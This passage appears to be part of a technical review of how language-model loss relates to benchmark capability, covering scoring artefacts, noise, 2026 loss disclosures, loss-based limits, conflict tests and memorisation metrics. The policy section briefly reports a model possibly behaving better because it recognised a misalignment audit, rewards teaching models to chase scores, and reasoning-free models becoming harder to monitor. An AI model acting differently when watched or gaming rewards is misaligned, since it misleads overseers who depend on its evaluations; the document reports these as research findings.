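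Later training against a judge, a model that compares whole answers, again sharply reduced the second version's ability to extract short answers. The judge could read those answers, so a reward that doesn't measure the skill was not the only possible cause. Raj and colleagues suggest that the judge may have rated longer explanations above short extracts, but they did not test this. Training the weakened model to match its earlier checkpoint's predictions, without any reward, restored most of the lost skill.

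## How the gap between loss and capability is measured

A model can score much higher or lower just by changing how it presents its answers, as the 36-point gain on MATH showed. Measuring how far capability has fallen behind loss therefore requires as much care in scoring the task as in computing the loss. Researchers usually measure loss and task score on many models, estimate the typical relation between them, and see how far a particular model departs from it.

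### Fitting a curve

The models can be separate training runs or checkpoints from a single run. Researchers compute each one's loss on the same held-out text and its score on the same task, then fit a curve that turns a loss into an expected score. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, used

$$\text{error}(L) = \varepsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

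Here the error is the share of wrong answers, L is the held-out loss, and ε is the error of a model that predicts text very badly. The other two constants, k and γ, come from the fit.

In an invented example, the task is a test with four choices, so ε is 0.75, and the fit gives k = 4 and γ = 1. A model with a loss of 2.5 should get 58% right, and one with a loss of 2.2 should get 69%. If a new model has a loss of 2.2 but scores 60%, its gap is 9 percentage points. That gap is large if the other models lie within 2 points of the curve, but not unusual if they scatter by 10 points.

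Rank correlation is a simpler measure that needs no curve. Researchers rank n models by loss and again by score, take the difference d between each model's two ranks, and compute

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

If lower loss always goes with a higher score, ρ is 1. If the two are unrelated, ρ is close to 0.

The correlation between loss and benchmark scores can be misleadingly high when the checkpoints come from one run. Loss and most scores both improve as training goes on, so they correlate even if the score stopped improving near the end. A single correlation over the whole Steerling-8B run, for example, would combine the rise in its MMLU score with the later decline. Comparing changes between successive checkpoints, or analyzing the late part of the run separately, avoids this.

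### Scores that hide steady progress

A gap can also come from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts only if all of them are correct. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of success is p¹⁰, which equals e^(−10L) if L is the loss per token.

| Probability per token | Loss per token | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
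| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 0.511 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 90% |

The loss almost halves between the first row and the third, while the score hardly moves. Between 0.80 and 0.95, the loss falls by less, but the score rises by 49 points. Someone watching only the score would see a stall followed by a sudden gain, although the model improved throughout.

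A small test makes the stall look even flatter. A model with a 0.6 probability of getting each token right has a 55% chance of getting nothing right on a test of 100 questions, so it would often score the same as a model with no ability.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue that apparently sudden gains in ability can result from how answers are scored. Larger GPT-3 models had seemed to acquire arithmetic suddenly, but performance improved smoothly with size when they counted the wrong tokens in each answer. With a larger test set, even the smaller models scored above zero. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the sudden abilities that others had reported appeared under two scoring rules, one of which required the whole answer to match exactly. They also produced artificial jumps in image networks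 by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

All-or-nothing scoring does not explain every plateau. In the multiplication experiment of Bai and colleagues, the loss on the middle digits was also flat, so the model really was stuck. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a threshold, and the threshold remained when they used a continuous score. If rescoring the same outputs with partial credit also gives a flat curve, the plateau is probably real.

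Multiple-choice tests distort progress in another way, because the score depends on the probabilities the model gives to a few wrong answers as well as to the right one. As with Pythia and the repeated name, the correct answer can become more likely while the probability of a wrong one rises even more. The loss on the correct answer then falls, but the model still chooses wrongly.

### Bits per byte

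Many developers therefore measure the loss on the correct answer itself, given the question. This measure moves smoothly even when accuracy is at zero. To compare models that split text differently, they divide by the length of the answer in bytes, the units in which computers store text:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{total loss on the answer in nats}}{\ln 2 \times \text{number of bytes}}$$

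Suppose one model splits a 15-byte answer into three tokens with an average loss of 0.9 nats, and another splits it into five tokens with an average loss of 0.6 nats. The first model predicts the answer better, even though its loss per token is higher. Its total loss is 2.7 nats, or 0.26 bits per byte, compared with 3.0 nats, or 0.29 bits per byte, for the second.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this measure as an intermediate step in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. They trained a series of small models and used them to predict the accuracy of larger ones. They first predicted the loss on correct answers from model and data size, then predicted accuracy from that loss using an S-shaped curve. The small models took about 1% of the computing power of the large ones. On four multiple-choice tasks, the method predicted the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter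 and a 13-billion-parameter model to within 2 points. Its predictions were less accurate on four other tasks.

Bits per byte also has weaknesses. It penalises a model that would give the right answer in different words. If the reference answer is a long worked solution, most of its bytes are routine text, and the few that determine the result have little effect on the score. It also doesn't measure how likely the wrong options have become, so it can supplement accuracy but not replace it.

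### Noise between checkpoints

Before reading anything into a gap, researchers have to know how much the score moves by chance. Part of the noise comes from the number of questions. On a test with n questions and a true accuracy of a, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

For 350 questions and an accuracy of 75%, roughly the case of the protein-trained models, this comes to 2.3 points.

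A model's score on the same questions also varies from one checkpoint to the next, because each training step changes the parameters slightly. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) defines noise as how much one model's score varies over its last checkpoints, and compares it with signal, which is how widely a benchmark spreads the scores of different models. If the scores of five training designs span 6 points and the noise is 2 points, the benchmark can separate at least the best design from the worst, but if the scores span only 1 point, the ranking is mostly luck.

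One study found that averaging over the final checkpoints, dropping the noisiest subtasks and scoring by bits per byte all made benchmark scores more reliable. If the noise were independent between checkpoints, averaging five of them would reduce noise of 2 points to about 0.9. Neighbouring checkpoints share much of their noise, so the benefit is usually smaller.

Loss typically drops when a developer lowers the learning rate at the end of a run, so a checkpoint from the middle of one run is not comparable to the final model of another, even if both were trained on the same amount of text.

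### When one curve fits all the models

When scoring and noise are controlled, there is strong evidence that loss and capability are closely linked, provided the models learned from the same data. Du and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same collection of text and found that models with equal loss had about equal scores, whatever their size. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found that changing the pretraining data shifted the relation between loss on pretraining text and loss on tasks. Changing the model's size or training settings, or replacing a transformer with Mamba, made little difference.

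In a hypothetical example of how this affects the measurement, three models train on data set P and three others on data set Q, which contains more text useful for the task.

| Training data | Held-out loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2.8 | 40% |
| P | 2.6 | 46% |
| P | 2.4 | 52% |
| Q | 2.9 | 51% |
| Q | 2.7 | 57% |
| Q | 2.5 | 63% |

The rank correlation is 1 within each group but 0.49 over all six models. At equal loss, the models trained on Q score about 14 points higher than those trained on P. If a single curve were fitted to all six, every model trained on P would score lower than the curve predicts from its loss, although nothing went wrong in its training.

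The main evidence against a reliable link between loss and capability comes from *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), which reanalyzes published results and finds that a simple scaling law fitted well for only 18 of 46 tasks (39%). On the others, scores fell as loss improved, went up and down, jumped suddenly or followed no clear trend. Using different pretraining data, or different text to compute the loss, could change the trend or even which of two data sets looked better.

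These results conflict less than they seem to, because Gadre and colleagues predicted an average over tasks, which cancels many of the irregularities that Lourie and colleagues count. Gadre and colleagues' models also had at most 6.9 billion parameters. Models of that size score near chance on hard tasks, so some of the missing trends might appear at larger scale. But a developer who cares about one particular skill can't rely on an average, and 39% is low for anyone hoping to check that skill by watching the loss.

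Loss can track capability even across models trained on different data. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Yuzhen Huang and colleagues compared about 30 public models from many developers. They measured loss per character on text that matched each area of ability, such as code for programming tests, and averaged the benchmark scores within that area. The correlation between loss and average score was about −0.95. It is this strong partly because of the wide range of models and partly because of the choice of text. Loss on web pages would probably have predicted programming scores less well.

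Some of the remaining scatter comes from differences in how well each model's training prepared it for a test's format and style. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Guanhua Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) removed much of this difference by fine-tuning every model on the same practice material for a benchmark before testing it. Across 61 models and 24 benchmarks, this made the rankings on different benchmarks agree far more closely. It also restored the correlation between perplexity and benchmark scores, which had been mostly lost under ordinary testing.

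So a low pretraining loss often reflects ability that an ordinary test fails to bring out. But the method measures what a model can do after some fine-tuning, and a user who gets the model without that fine-tuning may still find that it can't do the task. The method also can't compare base models with complete fairness, because fine-tuning can harm heavily trained ones more.

### Equal loss, very different capability

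Researchers can now test the link between loss and capability on the largest models as well. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's log-perplexity series, which runs from GPT-3.5 to an unreleased model. It gives the loss of each base model (the model after pretraining) on held-out code from OpenAI's own software. In response, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December.

*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives many of the values, along with scores on AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI combines many benchmarks into one scale.

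| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| **Anthropic** | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
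| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic and OpenAI measured loss on different data, so only losses from the same company are comparable. The AECI scores are not fully comparable either, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their publicly available form.

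From GPT-4o to o3, the loss fell by 0.002 nats and the index rose by 22 points. The three Claude Sonnet models have the same loss, but their index scores differ by 10.5 points. These gains came with almost no change in pretraining loss, the reverse of cases in which loss falls but the skill does not appear. Kaplan attributes such gains to large-scale reinforcement learning, which the base model's loss does not reflect.

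A crude way to measure the gap is to draw a straight line through the losses and scores of two models, then compare another model's actual score with the one the line predicts. Two points are too few for a reliable estimate. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are not reasoning models, and GPT-4.5 has a loss 0.028 nats lower than GPT-4o's and a score 10 points higher. The line through them predicts a score of about 128 for o3, which is 21 points below its actual score. The same line predicts 178 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is close to its actual score even though Astra is also a reasoning model.

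The rank correlation between loss and capability, however, is 0.98 across the ten Anthropic models in the table, with ties taken into account. It is high because the models span nearly two and a half years, during which both measures improved a great deal. Even so, scores among the Sonnets differ by as much as 10.5 points, and the August internal model scores below Opus 5.5 despite its lower loss. For the five OpenAI models, the correlation is only 0.62.

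Reinforcement learning may not be the only reason capabilities accelerated. Epoch AI, which maintains ECI, notes in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that heavier reinforcement learning, more computing power at the time of use and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months. Capabilities accelerated around then on Epoch AI's other measures, but not on an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of coding tasks that allow only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on such conditions, which would mean that it raised some capabilities far more than others.

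### A break in the loss that the scores do not show

The OpenAI series contains a second mismatch, in the opposite direction. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the series. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 nats a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The factor ranges from about four to ten, depending on the fitting method.

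Small differences in loss have a large effect over a long passage. The fall from 0.904 to 0.761 raises the typical probability of the next token only from 40% to 47%, but it makes the correct text of a 100-token passage about 1.6 million times as likely.

Two capability indices, ECI and METR's own, show no break at that time, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. They should have shown one if loss tracked capability closely. The report describes a research note in which Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR offer a possible reason. Besides differing in loss, models differ in how well they use many output tokens, for example to reason through a problem. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes, and the balance between this progress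 and progress in lowering loss has varied over time at OpenAI.

This would fit both mismatches. Better use of long answers would have raised the index while the loss was flat, and better pretraining would have accounted for a larger share of the rise in 2026. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis, and the note had less review than its full reports. An index point also does not represent a fixed amount of ability, so a steady rise in ECI does not prove that ability rose steadily.

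The timing of the capability gains supports the view that reinforcement learning contributed to them. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), observes that OpenAI's ECI slope roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, around when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's slope also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, perhaps when large-scale reinforcement learning began to work well there. The data are sparse, so other causes remain possible.

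Some also question whether the break in the loss is real. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the series may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and OpenAI concedes that it had little held-out data. The philosopher Toby Ord suggests that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz considers possible but unlikely.

In another objection, gw (2026) accepts the figures but disputes their interpretation. gw argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, around March 2026. If so, the steep section shows a company catching up and is weak evidence about the future rate of progress.

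Anthropic's figures give this some support. Its models' loss fell by about 0.018 nats a year from Claude 1 (0.313 in March 2023) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), and by about 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview (0.250 in April 2026) to the November internal model. The later rate is about 2.4 times the earlier one, compared with seven times at OpenAI. METR also sees a faster fall in 2026, but finds the change less distinct than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept declining while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The exact rates mean little because they are based on so few models.

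### Setting limits by loss

Pachocki published the series to support a policy. Under it, each developer would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models reached a particular milestone.

Loss is useful for this purpose because it summarizes a broad range of abilities in one number and doesn't saturate as a benchmark does when models answer nearly every question correctly. Developers can compute it before reinforcement learning begins, so it may help them anticipate abilities that nobody has written a test for yet. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural metric to build limits around.

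Loss also has an advantage over training compute, the measure used in current law. California and New York both use 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training as a threshold for their rules on frontier models. According to Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan agrees that loss now tracks capability much better than training compute does.

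He objects to basing a limit on loss, and the OpenAI figures are his best evidence. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. The objection is hard to answer if loss is the only criterion, though Pachocki's proposal allows for other measurements.

According to 机器之心, Kaplan also argues that a limit on loss would make loss a weaker measure. A developer could skip the final reduction in the learning rate, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test text diverge from that of the training data. Each would make the loss look worse with little or no harm to the finished model. Customers do not choose models for their low loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing by making it look worse. To make a capability index look worse, the developer would have to sell a weaker product or misreport the results. Outside evaluators could prevent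 some of this by choosing the test text themselves, but they would need access to the training process to notice an unusual learning rate.

He also argues that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards small base models with very intensive reinforcement learning. He considers this more dangerous because a fault in one reward can teach a model to chase scores. As evidence, he cites an automated audit of misaligned behaviour, in which lower scores are better. Four models that went through the same round of post-training scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, from the smallest base model to the largest.

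Kaplan admits that this evidence is thin. It covers only four models, and the one with the best result, Fable 5.2, was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which could improve its behaviour during the audit. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve too.

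Anthropic's counter-proposal keeps loss as an early warning and adds capability indices measured after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would test models before release. Mowshowitz, writing before Anthropic's reply, wanted every frontier developer to publish its loss figures even if outsiders could not compare them between companies, because the trend within one family of models is the most useful information at first.

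## Tests of behaviour that separate memorising, shortcuts and general rules

A model that scores lower than its loss predicts may have memorised its examples, learned a shortcut or learned only part of a rule. Unlike its loss or score, its answer to a well-chosen question can show which of these happened. For example, a model that adds 47 and 38 and gets 75 is probably ignoring carries.

### Questions on which the pattern and the rule disagree

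A simple heuristic and a general rule usually predict the same word in ordinary text. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) suggests that simple heuristics can describe much of what language models do. The three it studies are how common a word is, how often it follows the words before it, and how close it is in meaning to the context. A conflict test uses questions on which such a heuristic and the general rule give different answers.

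Wen and colleagues built six such tests and ran them on checkpoints of two open model families, OLMo3 and Apertus. In five of them, the prompt gives examples before the question.

| Test | Examples in the prompt | Question | Answer from the pattern | Answer from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | Good film reviews labelled negative, bad ones positive | "a smile on your face" | Positive | Negative |
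| Repeated answer | Equations whose answer is always 83 | −25 = −41 + a | 83 | 16 |
| Successive answers | Sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3 | 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
| Plausible claims | Claims that are obviously true or obviously false | A day on Mercury lasts longer than its year | False | True |
| Intuitive answer | None | A bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more. What does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
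| Hidden identity | 90 to 102 facts about an unnamed historical figure | What is your doctor's name? | No fixed answer | The name of that figure's doctor |

Except in the hidden-identity test, the researchers compared the probabilities of the two answers, so a badly formatted reply could not count as a mistake.

The results changed abruptly between checkpoints. On subtraction and addition with successive answers, OLMo3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, while the loss and ordinary benchmark scores looked steady. With 494 questions, the standard error at 81% is about 2 points, so the choice of questions can't explain the collapse.

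In one hidden-identity test, OLMo3-32B named the figure about 90% of the time from two trillion training tokens onwards. On questions that needed a further step, such as the doctor's name, its accuracy swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. This second result is less reliable because each figure had only five questions, so one changed answer could move the score by 20 points.

Larger models followed the rule more often. OLMo3-7B stayed near 0% on one letter-counting test throughout pretraining, whereas OLMo3-32B often got the same kind of question right and then suddenly stopped. The 8B and 70B Apertus models also showed swings.

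Wen and colleagues tested several ordinary explanations:

- **Noisy testing.** Scores on ten common datasets stayed stable. An earlier version of the study by Wen and colleagues reports 80% to 100% accuracy on the review and topic datasets when the labels were correct.
- **A strict scoring rule.** The swings remained when the researchers used the difference between the two answers' probabilities instead of accuracy.
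- **Jitter from one training step to the next.** One more step hardly changed the probabilities, even at a learning rate of 0.01.

These checks make a measurement error unlikely. They don't exclude a slower drift, since many training steps lie between checkpoints 20 billion tokens apart.

The researchers' explanation that circuits compete for capacity is still a hypothesis. In a small experiment, they continued training OLMo3-32B on data from parts of the original run that had favoured either the pattern or the rule. Each selection kept the model using the intended one, while randomly chosen data made it switch between them more often. This is fair evidence that the data matter, but it doesn't show that circuits compete.

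The model may still have been able to subtract even though it scored 0%. Models learn to continue text during pretraining, and after 32 answers in numerical order, the next number is a sensible continuation. A conflict test only shows which method determines the answer, so it can't rule out that the model has other methods available.

A single test also does not measure a general state of the model. Across checkpoints, flipped-label results on two collections of film reviews had a correlation of only 0.43, and results on reviews were almost unrelated to results on topic classification. The correlation was strong only between reworded versions of the same collection.

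The tests still helped to choose a checkpoint. Wen and colleagues picked one that did consistently well on them, at 4.5 trillion tokens, and one that did badly, at 4.9 trillion. After the same mathematics training, the two scored 36.3% and 29.8% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. After general post-training, they scored 53% and 21% on resistance to attacks that supply the opening of a harmful answer for the model to continue. However, the team chose this pair for its large difference in test results, so the comparison doesn't show how well the tests would rank typical checkpoints.

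### Changed and newly written questions

Changing a benchmark question should make a memorised answer wrong. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each one 50 times with new names and numbers, keeping the reasoning steps the same. Of 25 models, 21 did better on the original problems than on the typical new version.

Changing the numbers in a question lowered scores more than changing the names did. Memorised answers would produce this result, because changing the numbers usually changes the correct answer, while changing the names does not.

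The scores also varied across the 50 versions of the test, by more than 12 points for one model, which Mirzadeh and colleagues take as a sign of fragile reasoning. But with only 100 questions per version, chance alone could produce that much variation. If a model had an independent 80% chance of answering each question correctly, the standard error would be 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 scores would typically differ by about 18. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* re-evaluates 20 open models with a method that allows some questions to be harder than others. It finds that the drops are often statistically weak and come partly from biases in the dataset.

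Adding an irrelevant clause to a problem cut the models' accuracy by up to 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause generally did not help.

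*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this test with GPT-4o and two newer Claude models. The original problems with extra clauses were never released, so the study used one model to write new ones and another, GPT-5.5, to check whether each extra clause was irrelevant. Only 117 of 945 problems passed. One rejected clause said that a review had changed three of a basketball player's baskets from three-pointers to two-pointers, which could well affect the total. Accuracy on the unfiltered problems fell much as it had in 2024. On the 117 that passed, it fell by at most 2 points, and no drop was statistically distinguishable from zero.

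Ambiguous questions therefore probably account for much of the effect in current models. However, the filter may also remove some fair but difficult questions, because other strong models will probably find a clause obviously irrelevant if GPT-5.5 does.

Irrelevant information can still cause errors on harder material. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on problems from a graduate economics exam. When the models did not have to explain their answers, adding a red herring cut accuracy from 55.2% to 43.6%. It barely changed how consistent their answers were over five rounds of testing, with scores of 0.867 and 0.860. Repeating a question would not have revealed the problem, because a model that relies on a misleading cue can give the same wrong answer each time.

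Changing the numbers in a problem also leaves its template unchanged, so a model may recognise the template. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* by paying people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models. They matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to those in GSM8K. People solved an average of 4.07 of the old problems and 4.36 of the new ones in 15 minutes, so GSM1k was no harder.

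The worst models scored 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, and the Phi and Mistral families scored lower at almost every size. The leading models of the time scored about the same on both. Models that gave the GSM8K test text a higher probability tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of about 0.6, so memorisation probably caused part of the gap. But even Phi-2, whose score fell by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems. It had probably memorised some test questions and also learned a method that worked on others.

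Rewording changes less than a new problem does, but it can show whether success depends on one particular wording. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, generated several wordings of each question and kept those that other models judged equivalent. If a model answers a share A of a question's wordings correctly, then over k randomly chosen wordings

$$\text{Access@}k = \text{mean of } 1-(1-A)^k, \qquad \text{Reliable@}k = \text{mean of } A^k$$

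where the mean is over all questions. Access@k is pass@k with different wordings instead of repeated samples, and Reliable@k is the chance that every attempt succeeds.

Suppose one model correctly answers half of the questions under every wording and the rest under none. Its Access@k and Reliable@k are both 50% for any k. Another model correctly answers every question under half of the question's wordings. Its average accuracy is also 50%, but its Access@5 is 97% and its Reliable@5 is 3%.

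Real differences are smaller but still large enough to change a ranking. On MMLU, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same average, but Llama 3 8B scored 10.0 points higher on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points lower on Access@5. For 37% of MMLU questions and 20% to 24% of GSM8K questions, whether the typical model answered correctly depended on the wording.

Random variation in sampling explains only part of why answers to differently worded versions of a question differ in correctness. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, two answers from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. The same pattern appeared in 11 of 12 comparisons.

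Even strong models from late 2026 are not fully consistent on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a group. Much of that drop would be expected even if errors were independent, because a model with a 97% chance of getting each answer right would get four in a row right 88.5% of the time.

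At least one of five models also had to fail the original prompt in each group during development, so the scores are weak evidence of how often models fail on easy tasks in general. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. A model that miscounts the mugs in a picture may just see poorly, so inconsistency on such questions isn't good evidence of memorisation or a shortcut.

### Holding out longer inputs and new combinations

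New questions of the usual kind may still leave the hard cases almost untested. When two long numbers are added, a carry from the units column passes through the next three columns only if the units digits add up to at least ten and the digits in each of those columns add up to nine. For random digits, the chance is

0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00045,

or about one sum in 2,200. A model that fails on every such sum but gets all the others right would score 99.95%, and a random test of 1,000 sums has a 64% chance of containing none of them.

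A structural split puts a whole class of cases in the test set instead of choosing cases at random. Here the training data would contain only short chains of carries and the test data only long ones. A model that has learned the general rule should still do well, while one that has learned a separate response to each short chain should fail.

*GSM-Symbolic* includes a simpler test of this kind, although it did not control the length of problems the models had seen in training. In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. A harder version lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes, so the call costs $24. The hardest version also gives a 25% discount on bills above $10, which reduces the cost to $18. Accuracy fell with each added clause, by a larger amount each time.

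Mirzadeh and colleagues see this as a sign that the models match patterns instead of reasoning. If a model made independent errors at a constant rate per step, its accuracy would fall slightly less with each added step. With 98% accuracy per step, it would solve 92.2% of four-step problems, 90.4% of five-step ones and 88.6% of six-step ones. But the added clauses may not be equally hard. Applying a discount that depends on the total is a different kind of step from using another price per minute, and Mirzadeh and colleagues note that one more clause doesn't always mean one more step.

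Another structural split holds out combinations of familiar parts. Suppose a model learns to describe objects in ten colours and ten shapes. The training data leave out ten of the 100 combinations, such as red circles, but include other red objects and other circles. A model that handles colour and shape separately can describe a red circle correctly, but one that has stored a description for each combination has none for it. A random split of the pictures would put red circles in both the training and test sets, so the test would not distinguish the two models. The bird study used a milder version, in which landbirds over water were rare in training but not absent.

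A good score on a structural split is strong evidence of a rule that extends at least that far. A bad score is harder to interpret, because a model can fail the test and still have learned something more general than its examples. The arithmetic model that failed on every held-out combination of 5 and 7 had no general rule covering those sums. The graph-search model, however, trained on up to 12 steps and also worked at 13 and 14, so it had generalised beyond its examples even though it failed on longer searches. Longer inputs can also cause failures for unrelated reasons, such as token positions that never occurred in training. Testing several lengths helps, because a sudden fall just beyond the longest training example suggests a limit set by the training data, while a gradual decline may come from accumulating errors.

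### Measuring memorisation directly

Researchers can also measure how much a model's prediction of a particular text depends on having seen that text in training. The cleanest way is to insert a random code into the training data, because the model can predict the code only from memory. The same is true of the random sequences that Morris and colleagues used.

The usual measure is exposure. Let R be the set of codes that could have been planted. After training, the researchers rank them by the probability the model gives them, with the most probable at rank 1. Then

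$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2(\text{rank of the planted code})$$

With four-digit codes, |R| is 10,000. A planted code at rank 1 has an exposure of 13.3 bits, and one in the middle of the list has an exposure of 1 bit. A code that was not in the training data has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of an exposure of 10 bits or more. The method requires planting the codes before training, and it measures memorisation of random codes, which may differ from memorisation of ordinary text.

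For ordinary text, a common test gives the model the beginning of a training passage, p, and checks whether it gives the true ending, s, a high probability. A high probability does not prove memorisation. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(s \mid p) = P(s) \times \frac{P(p \mid s)}{P(p)}$$

so it can be high simply because the ending is common. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, give the example "The murder was committed by John Doe". A model may complete this sentence correctly without remembering it, because "John Doe" is a common placeholder name.

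Counterfactual memorisation removes this ambiguity by comparing models trained with and without the passage x:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\left[Q(A(S), x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{S' \not\ni x}\left[Q(A(S'), x)\right]$$

Here A(S) is the model trained on data set S, and Q measures how well that model predicts x. The averages cover different data sets and random training runs. The score is zero if the model predicts x equally well without training on it. Computing the score takes a lot of compute. Tiwari and colleagues had to train 50 extra models for each random seed to score 50 passages from Wikipedia text.

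Their prior-aware metric needs only the finished model. It counts a passage as memorised if

$$P(s \mid p) > m \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{P(s \mid p)}{P(s)} > n$$

where m and n are chosen thresholds. The first condition picks out endings that the model is reasonably likely to produce. The second removes endings that it would also produce after many other beginnings. To estimate P(s), the researchers take c random beginnings q₁, q₂ and so on from the training data and average the model's predictions:

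$$\hat P(s) = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} P(s \mid q_i)$$

Each estimate used 5,000 beginnings. The invented example below compares the measures on three passages, with m set to 0.01 and n to 100. The counterfactual score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability with the passage in training to the probability without it.

| | Common name | Rare product code | Number sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
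| Beginning and ending | "I live in the" / "United States of America" | A shop listing / its product code | "2, 4, 6, 8" / "10, 12, 14" |
| Probability of the ending after its own beginning | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Average probability after random beginnings | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| Ratio of the two | 15 | 3,000 | 90,000 |
| Prior-aware verdict | Not memorised | Memorised | Memorised |
| Probability if training leaves out the passage | 0.28 | 0.00012 | 0.88 |
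| Counterfactual score | 0.07 | 7.8 | 0.02 |

All three endings have a high probability, so the simple test would count them all as memorised. The prior-aware metric correctly excludes the common name and correctly counts the product code as memorised. It wrongly counts the number sequence as memorised too, because the ending is rare in general but follows from its beginning by a rule. The ratio shows that the beginning and ending are closely connected, but not whether the model memorised the connection or worked it out.

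The prior-aware and counterfactual scores had a correlation of 0.71 on the 50 Wikipedia passages. This somewhat overstates their agreement, since both scores include the logarithm of P(s | p) in the finished model. Tiwari and colleagues recommend the prior-aware score for ranking passages rather than as an exact substitute for the counterfactual score.

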